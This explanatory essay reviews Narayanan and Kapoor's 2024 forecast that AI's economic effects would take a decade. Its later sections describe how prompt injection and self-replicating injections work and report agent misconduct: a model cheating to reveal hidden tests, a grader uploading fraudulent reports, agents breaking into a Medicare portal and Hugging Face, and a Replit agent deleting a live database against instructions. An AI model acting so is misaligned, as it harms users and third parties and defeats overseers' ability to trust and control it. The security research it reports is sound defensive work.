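# Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 forecast that AI companies would turn from "creating gods" to "building products"

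## What the August 2024 post argued

In August 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* in their newsletter. They argued that the leading AI companies had neglected the gap between what AI models can do and what people can get done with them. The companies were starting to correct this mistake, they argued, but AI's large effects on society and the economy would still take a decade or more to arrive. The "gods" of the title are machines that would match or surpass people at nearly all mental work, which the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, beyond that, superintelligence.

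Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor was a doctoral candidate after working on AI at Facebook. Their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, had more than 60,000 readers by their count and mainly exposed AI applications they thought dubious or harmful. In 2025 they turned to AI's longer-term future and renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after an essay they had published that April. They now class the August 2024 post as an application of that essay's framework, although the post came out eight months before the essay.

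The technology in question was the large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and which powers chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and developers charge by the token. Companies were also starting to build agents, which are LLM-based systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to complete a task. Nobody had yet released a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using more tokens per answer. OpenAI's first, o1, came out a few weeks after the post.

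Investors were worried about how much money was going into AI. In Goldman Sachs' report *GEN AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (25 June 2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to do little for the US economy over the next ten years. Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, doubted that the technology could solve problems complex enough to justify its cost, though three of his colleagues were more hopeful. Goldman Sachs estimated that spending on data centres, chips, the power grid and other things would total about a trillion dollars over the coming years. Narayanan and Kapoor opened their post with the same figure and the same talk of a bubble, and offered an explanation of how the industry had reached that point.

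### Models without products

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT's success misled AI companies. People found uses for it that nobody had planned, and developers mistook these proofs of concept for products. Because one LLM could attempt almost any task, companies acted as if they did not need to look for product-market fit, which means having a product that enough people want and will pay for.

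Narayanan and Kapoor argued that OpenAI and Anthropic built models and left users to work out what to do with them. For example, the ChatGPT app took six months to reach iPhones and eight to reach Android phones. They thought this neglect also hurt the technology's reputation, because bad actors will put effort into adapting a raw tool while ordinary users wait for something easy, so misuse outpaced legitimate use. They gave no figures for this. The late apps show where OpenAI's attention was, but they are weak evidence that a product was missing, since people were already using the website in ways OpenAI hadn't planned.

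Google and Microsoft made the opposite mistake and rushed AI into everything they sold with too little testing. Microsoft's early chatbot, Sydney, produced threats and declarations of love in 2023, and a year later Google's Gemini image generator produced historical figures of implausible ethnicity. In May, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) had shared a similar account from someone who had just left Google and who said its AI projects were driven by panic about being left behind rather than by user need. This is one insider's view, and it covers only Google. Narayanan and Kapoor were kinder to Apple and expected users to like its slower introduction of AI features. They also thought Meta's plan to fill its advertising-funded social media with AI-made content made business sense, whatever its effect on society.

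### How the wording changed

Narayanan had expressed the idea publicly before August. In a remark that Willison quoted on 15 May 2024, he welcomed AI companies' move away from "scaling and AGI dreams" and towards cost and what customers value. On 16 July Willison quoted a longer version, which already contained most of the diagnosis and the line about gods. In that version, OpenAI and Anthropic both "seem to be transitioning" from research labs into something like regular product companies. In the August post, that sentence mentions only OpenAI. The post describes Anthropic as the place where OpenAI researchers who cared more about AGI were going, although it too had "recognized the need to build products".

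The title is therefore broader than the evidence in the post. Of the companies discussed, only OpenAI was plainly turning from "creating gods" to "building products". Anthropic was partly doing so. Google and Microsoft had always had products, so they needed to make a different change, and they were making it slowly.

The weakest claim in the August post, almost unchanged from July, is about OpenAI's board dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, days before he returned. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that, human-interest elements aside, the dispute was "fundamentally" about the shift from creating gods to building products. Their forecast does not depend on this claim. In March 2024, five months before the post, OpenAI published the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm that had reviewed the affair. WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, and found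 that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Two of those who had moved against Altman testified in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former board member, described a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's "honesty and candor" and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Commercial hurry may have fed the distrust, but on this evidence the dispute was mostly about the human-interest elements that Narayanan and Kapoor set aside.

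### The argument in five steps

The forecast comes in the post's closing paragraph, as a reply to AI "boosters" who infer from fast-improving capabilities that massive social and economic effects must be close. (Capability here means what a system can do at least some of the time.) Laid out in order, the reply runs:

1. Forecasts of rapid gains in capability rest on weak extrapolation from past trends.
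2. Even if capability does rise fast, five barriers stand between a capable model and a useful product.
3. These barriers are sociotechnical, meaning that they depend on how people and institutions behave as well as on engineering, so progress on them will be slow.
4. Even once developers overcome them, organisations must fit AI into their existing products and ways of working, and train people to use it well.
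5. Large effects will therefore take "a decade or more rather than a year or two".

The five barriers, in the authors' order, are:

- Cost: long conversations and repeated attempts at a task are expensive, even after a hundredfold fall in price for the same capability in 18 months.
- Reliability: a system that books the right holiday nine times in ten is capable of the task, but people expect software to work every time.
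- Privacy: a useful assistant needs emails, documents and other personal data, both to learn from and to act on.
- Safety and security: models fail by accident, people misuse them, and attackers can use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that it acts against its user.
- User interface: people need a way to catch costly errors without constant interruptions, which is hardest when they are talking to the system aloud.

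Narayanan and Kapoor spent only one sentence on the weakness of capability forecasts because they had already covered it in June 2024. They had argued then that scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data with more computation, would eventually run out. Scaling laws describe how much better a larger model predicts the next word, but they can't be used to predict which new abilities will follow. A trend line also doesn't show when the trend will end. Processor clock speeds climbed until the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much for too little benefit.

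The charge of "sloppy thinking" does not fit every forecaster, however. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, examined whether scaling could continue through 2030. For each possible bottleneck, they conservatively estimated supply and calculated the largest training run it would allow. They concluded that AI might advance as much by the end of the decade as it had between GPT-2 in 2019, which wrote rudimentary text, and GPT-4 in 2023. They largely set aside whether developers would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars this required.

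In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor described three news reports in quick succession in late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. For a few weeks the sceptics seemed to be right, but o1 had already provided another way to increase capability, by using more computation while answering. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor came close to giving up the first premise when they called the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 technical predictions "eerily accurate". They added that he had mostly been wrong about social effects, which they consider harder to predict than technical capabilities.

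The forecast depends little on the doubts about forecasting. The closing paragraph introduces the barriers with "More importantly, even if AI capability does improve rapidly", and everything after that is meant to hold without those doubts. A second "even if" covers the case where developers solve all five problems. The forecast then depends entirely on the claim that organisations change slowly, which gets one sentence, while the barriers get five subsections. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this claim in their 2025 guide, where they distinguished the time users take to learn a tool from the structural, organisational and legal changes that a technology may need. Their example was air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

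The inference from "sociotechnical" to "slow" is also weaker than it looks. Cost is mostly an engineering problem, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures it was falling very quickly. They wrote that nobody knew whether developers could build deterministic systems out of LLMs, whose output is partly random. That makes reliability a research problem, and research problems are sometimes solved suddenly. "Sociotechnical" describes privacy and the user interface much better. Narayanan and Kapoor also drew a conclusion about the economy at large from barriers to *consumer* products such as travel agents, email assistants and talking glasses. Much of the economy consists of firms buying tools for trained staff who can check the results.

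Narayanan and Kapoor also did not quantify "massive" effects, so their forecast is hard to score. The dates are clearer, since "a year or two" ended in August 2026 and a decade ends in 2034.

### Smaller predictions and open questions

Narayanan and Kapoor presented the pivot in the title as an observation of a change already under way, and they approved of it. Alongside their main forecast, about the decade, they made two minor ones that could fail without affecting it. They guessed that Apple would force Google and Microsoft into a more careful approach. They also predicted that Anthropic's policy of not training its generative models on users' data without explicit permission, which they admired, would put the company at a disadvantage if it embraced products more fully.

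Narayanan and Kapoor declined to make any prediction about the bubble. *At some point you've got to make money* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Covello was still asking in June 2026 when the investment would pay off. Narayanan and Kapoor also said they did not know why nobody had seen an AI worm, an attack that spreads from one user's assistant to the next, in the wild. Researchers had shown that such worms were possible at least in theory. The reason may have been the companies' defences or the small number of people using assistants.

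### First reactions

Early readers mostly took the post as advice on building products. On 19 August, Willison quoted its passage on reliability. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a short notice that listed the five barriers but left out the timescale. In the comments, a Microsoft developer recommended Guidance, the company's open-source tool. It blocks tokens that do not match what a user expects, which can guarantee the form of an answer but not that the answer is true.

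Narayanan argued for the bigger claim in 20VC's *Arvind Narayanan* (2024), a podcast interview with Harry Stebbings on 27 August. He disputed the common view that more computation will keep bringing equal gains in performance, and discussed how fast models were becoming a commodity. That gives the contrast between gods and products an economic meaning, because the owner of a god could set its price, while sellers of a commodity have to compete on what they build around it. Two days later, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast to warn that AI could drive humanity extinct, spent over an hour on the interview in *Arvind Narayanan's Makes AI Sound Normal* (2024). He also discussed its picture of AI as a future commodity rather than a superintelligent god.

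Someone with that outlook could reply that the post's argument survives rapid progress only if more capable AI does not remove the barriers itself. A system that could check its own work, recognise a malicious instruction and rebuild a firm's software around itself would shorten the work on products and the reorganisation after it. Narayanan and Kapoor did not address this in August 2024. In their 2025 guide they supplied the missing premise that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also said that neither a disappointing model (as OpenAI's GPT-5 had just been for many people) nor a new breakthrough should change a reader's mind about their thesis. If they are right, benchmark scores cannot refute the forecast, and the evidence has to come from what people and firms do with AI.

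## Cost and reliability, tested by reasoning models and coding agents

### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated the fall in cost with two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had cost $20 per million tokens, while the more capable GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents, about 133 times less. This comparison slightly overstates the fall, because 15 cents was the price of input tokens only. Output tokens cost 60 cents per million, about 33 times less than GPT-3.5's price.

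At these prices, even a long chat costs little, although a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply. If each of a hundred exchanges adds 500 tokens, the model processes about 2.5 million tokens in total, which costs $50 at the older price and 38 cents at the newer one. Prices kept falling after the post. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of a fixed level of performance was dropping between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level.

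Reasoning models raised customers' bills. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the preview of o1, a hundred times GPT-4o mini's price, and customers also paid for the model's reasoning, which they couldn't see. The extra tokens had some benefit, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration in several measures of capability at about the time these models appeared.

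Agents use far more tokens still. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, credited Google with publishing the cost of an operating system that a team of its agents wrote in May 2026. The run used 2.6 billion tokens and cost $916.92, or about 35 cents per million tokens. The same number of tokens would have cost $52,000 at GPT-3.5's price. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that top researchers at OpenAI were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would buy about 65 billion tokens at the Google project's average price.

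Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that cost might soon stop being a serious concern in most applications. They were probably right about most applications, since few chats run to a hundred exchanges. They were wrong about the most ambitious agents because, as they had noted themselves, when more computation improves results, people spend what they save on more computation. But high costs only deter people if the work isn't worth it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's internal use of agents with the cost of human labour, which is a much easier standard to meet than the price of a consumer app.

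### What retries can buy

In the post, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that cost would keep mattering because of retries. LLMs are partly random, so a later attempt may succeed where the first one failed. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). To benefit, the user needs a verifier, such as a software test or a proof checker, to check whether each answer is correct. In *AI Agents That Matter*, from July 2024, Kapoor, Ströbl and colleagues had shown that simple retry strategies could match much more elaborate agents on a standard set of coding problems, at a fraction of the cost.

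Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose this one also passes 10% of wrong answers. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. As the model makes more attempts, accuracy levels off at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 81%. If it stops after five, the user gets a right answer 73% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time and nothing the remaining 10%.

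Ströbl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* in November 2024. The ceiling is lower for weaker models. With a 5% chance of a correct answer per attempt and the same verifier, accuracy levels off at 34%, so a cheap model cannot always match an expensive one by trying more often. The researchers also found that, under realistic assumptions about the harm from wrong answers, the best number of attempts could be below ten. This substantially qualifies the August post, which had described "thousands, or even millions" of retries as a good way to improve the odds.

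The assumption of independence is also too optimistic. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited attempts, its success rate on those tasks would not exceed about two thirds.

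A capable model may also find ways round the verifier. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than it had with any public model on the same agent set-up. In one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The final score depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. The 10% in the example therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, and it may rise as models improve.

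### From 90% to 100%

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is capable of, and how badly it fails when it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the techniques that make a system right 90% of the time are unlikely to make it right every time. Errors also compound. If the AI travel agent in their example has to make five bookings for a trip, each with a 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

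Narayanan and Kapoor gave little support for the claim about techniques. They observed that systems which learn from statistics rarely achieve perfect accuracy, and that the successes of machine learning, such as ad targeting and weather forecasting, never needed it.

If a verifier lets the travel agent check each booking and retry once after a mistake, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole trip 95% of the time. This only works if the first mistake is harmless, and some mistakes are permanent. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions forbidding it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage but doesn't make the model more dependable.

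Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cited the Replit case as an example of what ordinary benchmarks miss. Narayanan was also among the researchers, so this is the closest thing to the pair's own test of their 2024 claim. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA they used the 165 tasks of its validation set, which involve browsing the web and handling files. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Every agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. They measured four things:

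- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds after those changes.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, for instance by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this could do.

They left safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters.

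The measure of consistent outcomes needs some explanation. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, it scores (2*p* − 1)². The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25, and the formula divides the variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that succeeds four times in five therefore scores 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04, and five in five give 1. (The team corrected this calculation after readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint.)

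Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the team merely reworded a request.

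The results support the 2024 claim, but less strongly than the headline finding implies. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. A better model that solves the task four times in five scores only 0.36, although any user would prefer it. Some of the apparent stagnation may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks that were once beyond them. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggested that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, but the way consistency is scored could be part of the reason. Two of the three robustness measures were also close to their maximum for most models, so about two ninths of the overall score had little room to rise.

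The team acknowledged that the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and left Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for later. That is a significant gap because those two are among the products with which agents have made the most progress.

In an appendix, they addressed the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. They accepted this for a model that is always right, but replied that current models are far from that and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. They added that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, one on a known set of tasks and the other unpredictably. This last point is convincing, but the one about harder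 benchmarks is much less so, because a traveller's needs don't get harder when the benchmarks do. For a fixed task, models could keep improving until their remaining failures are too rare to matter.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's measurements suggest how quickly that might happen. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours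 by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this much too conservative, because METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

Nobody would use a travel agent that was right half the time, and the time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

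However, METR also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which is evidence against the claim about 90% and 100%. GPT-5's two horizons are about two and a half doublings apart. At the November pace, if the best agents finish a task half the time, their successors should finish it 80% of the time about nine months later. If METR's curve held up to 99%, going from 50% to 99% would take about eight doublings, or nearly two and a half years, and GPT-5's 99% horizon would be roughly 30 seconds.

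This is a rough extrapolation, and the curve is probably the wrong shape. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

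Agents' performance on work inside the AI companies looks much less impressive. Udinmwen reports that in OpenAI's own study, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such internal data with horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores. He found that, at 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For September's best models, his inferred horizon is 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

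Naam's comparison uses inferred horizons instead of METR's direct measurements, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, but this is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. Messier work and stricter standards probably explain much of it. METR finds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

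### Why software went faster

The large software rewrites of 2026 are the best evidence that unreliable agents can still do valuable work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with agents. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

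Rewriting existing software suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. Developers can run both on the same input and compare the results. If a change fails, they can discard it and try again, whereas an agent that books the wrong non-refundable flight can't undo the mistake. Automatic checks also help in training, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can grade them. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

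Recent tests of open-ended work support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that six leading models were tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

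Google's operating system falls somewhere in between, and Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues were sceptical of it. Google said its agents had worked from a single prompt, but that prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google did not define what counted as human help or report how many attempts came before the successful one, so $916.92 may be well below the full cost of the project. Students often write toy operating systems and post them online, and Google had not checked whether its agents copied any of that code. It also did not release the project's code or logs. The critics still accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

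Human review is the other check. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. This protection depends on how much of the output people read, and one engineer can't have read half a million lines closely in 11 days. In the largest rewrites, the tests must have done most of the checking.

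Narayanan and Kapoor had most of the parts of this argument in August 2024 but hadn't connected them. Their discussion of cost covered retries, and their discussion of user interface covered the user's need to step in when something goes wrong. In discussing reliability, they mentioned that they used agents heavily in their own work and had learned to work around the errors almost automatically. They took this as a warning, since developers with the same habit had overestimated what ordinary customers would put up with. They did not consider that people who were used to working around errors might themselves be a very large market, or that programmers, who already had tests and a way to undo mistakes, would be the first such market.

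## Privacy, security and user interface in AI assistants

A personal assistant that answers email, books travel and shops lacks most of the safeguards that programmers have. It also needs private data, such as the user's calendar when it moves a meeting. It has to read messages and web pages written by strangers, and it saves time only if it can act while its user is doing something else.

This is why the last three barriers in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* are hard to separate. A malicious email can do little to an assistant without access to private data, or to one whose user checks every action. In 2025 Willison called a very similar combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. A developer can make an assistant safer by removing any of these, but each helps make the assistant useful.

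### Private data

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between training a model on personal data and letting an assistant read that data to do its job. A user can refuse the training and still have a working assistant, but an email assistant can't work without access to email. They expected both uses to revive privacy concerns that LLMs had mostly avoided because they were trained on public web pages and books.

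Narayanan and Kapoor's example of access to user data was Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes a screenshot of a PC every few seconds so that the user can search past activity. They wrote that Microsoft had backtracked after an outcry, but the company only delayed the release. It limited Recall to its Windows Insider testing programme in June 2024, then released it in April 2025 on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI. According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, users now had to opt in, and Recall encrypted the screenshots and required Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system.

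These changes did not satisfy security researchers. GeekWire (2026) reported that the Swiss technologist Alexander Hagenah had tested the latest version of Recall and found that malware in an ordinary user's account could copy each screenshot as it passed through the computer's memory, where encrypted storage doesn't protect it. Signal, the private messaging app, now blocks Recall from capturing its windows on Windows 11 by default. Without such a block, one person's decision to use Recall also exposes the messages of everyone who writes to them. Recall supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against treating privacy as solved when "the data never leaves the device", a warning in which they cited Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker.

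GeekWire reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall as of April 2026. The share of people using it must be smaller still, since they have to opt in, but low use is due as much to the hardware requirements as to privacy. In January, the journalist Zac Bowden had reported that Microsoft was rethinking both Recall and its Copilot assistant.

Anthropic's refusal to train on users' data without explicit permission, which the post had expected to become a handicap, lasted only another year. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) allowed the company to train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans if the user agreed. Existing users who had not chosen by 8 October 2025 had to do so before they could keep using Claude. For those who agreed, Anthropic would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. The change did not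 apply to business customers.

Anthropic presented the change in how Claude.ai uses personal data as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use the data unless the user switched the setting off. The default matters a lot because many people click through such notices without changing anything.

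The prediction cannot be scored properly, because Anthropic dropped the policy before anyone could observe how much it would hold the company back in the long run. The company said it made the change because the data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, so it evidently saw some disadvantage in going without it. But it had already built Claude Code, its coding agent, under the old policy, which suggests that the disadvantage was not crippling.

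Assistants' access to users' other apps has since become the larger issue. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes from July 2026 that describe what data other companies receive when a user connects their services to Claude, and what data Anthropic receives when Claude completes tasks in those services. Users can still keep their conversations out of training, but an assistant can't work in a connected app without exchanging data with it.

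### Instructions from strangers

Narayanan and Kapoor divided safety and security problems into three classes:

- Accidental failures, such as the biases of Google's image generator. They thought these were fixable.
- Misuse, such as voice cloning. They thought that no model could be made impossible to misuse, so most defences had to come downstream, where the harm would occur.
- Hacking, including prompt injection. They thought companies were paying this the least attention.

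Prompt injection works because an LLM receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow only the user's instructions, but the model has no hard boundary between instructions and data, so it may follow instructions in an email it was only asked to summarise.

Attackers now try indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. In April 2026 Google published a search for these injections on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the researchers looked for known patterns in a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. They then removed false positives with an AI model and human review. According to SecurityWeek, many of the injections they found were pranks or attempts to keep AI agents away or manipulate search results,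 but some were malicious. A small number tried to make the AI send out private data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers' conclusion that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published methods at scale.

The search did not cover social media, and a search for known patterns will miss new ones. It also counted traps without counting their victims. Criminals have shown more interest since then. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described them developing tools against AI agents. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

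The best evidence that the danger of prompt injection is smaller than it sounds comes from a public challenge described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails and none succeeded, although the assistant's security instructions were only a few lines long. Anthropic had trained that model specifically to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval suspected that weaker models would have done worse.

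If the emails were independent and typical of real attacks, no successes in 6,000 attempts would mean, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a campaign of a million emails could still succeed 500 times. The test was also easier for the assistant than real work would be. It was told not to reply to emails, but a useful assistant has to reply to many, and after about 500 emails it wrote that it was probably the subject of a security exercise.

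An AI worm is a prompt injection that also makes the assistant pass the injection on. Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell whether good defences or low adoption had kept worms away, because either can stop a worm from spreading. Suppose an infected assistant sends the injection to 20 people, a quarter of them have assistants that read their mail, and a tenth of those assistants follow the injected instructions. Each infection then causes 20 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5 new ones, and the worm dies out. If three quarters of the recipients have such assistants, each infection causes 1.5 new ones and the worm spreads, even though the defences are the same.

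OpenAI has since produced the copying step in simulation. GPT-Red, its automated system for attacking its own models, found prompt injections that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into an outgoing email or a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found them in June and published the finding in September. The examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents infecting each other, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist such attacks.

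The term "AI worm" also refers to self-copying AI programs that break into devices by themselves, without having to deceive an assistant. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes Anthropic's research on these programs. In one demonstration, a program divided itself among 15 Android TV boxes. Anthropic has warned that such worms are "months away".

Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right to worry about hacking, but their charge of neglect is out of date. OpenAI now automates the search for these attacks, and Anthropic trains models against them, though neither measure solves the problem. Gavish (2026) wrote on behalf of Google's security team, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect prompt injection was not the kind of problem one "solves" and moves on from.

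### Were accidental failures fixable?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay for something. Its written reasoning addressed whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned". In another, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

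The best-documented incident is the breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to a public tip-off inbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay. He also said, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed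 personal information.

These cases fit badly into the post's three classes. Nobody was misusing the agents, and no outsider had hacked them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Common Dreams quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, who said that no malicious person had been involved and that "the AI itself was the attacker." The closest class is accidental failure, since OpenAI did not intend any of this. But the post's example of an accident was a biased picture, which anyone can see and report. The Medicare agent took a series of effective steps towards a goal OpenAI had given it, by means OpenAI would have forbidden. In Scientific American, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn rejected the idea that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had simply done as they were told, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way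 to complete the task.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no argument for the word "fixable". OpenAI has fixed some of the circumstances by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its grading and extending its monitoring. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI had only just added, should be standard.

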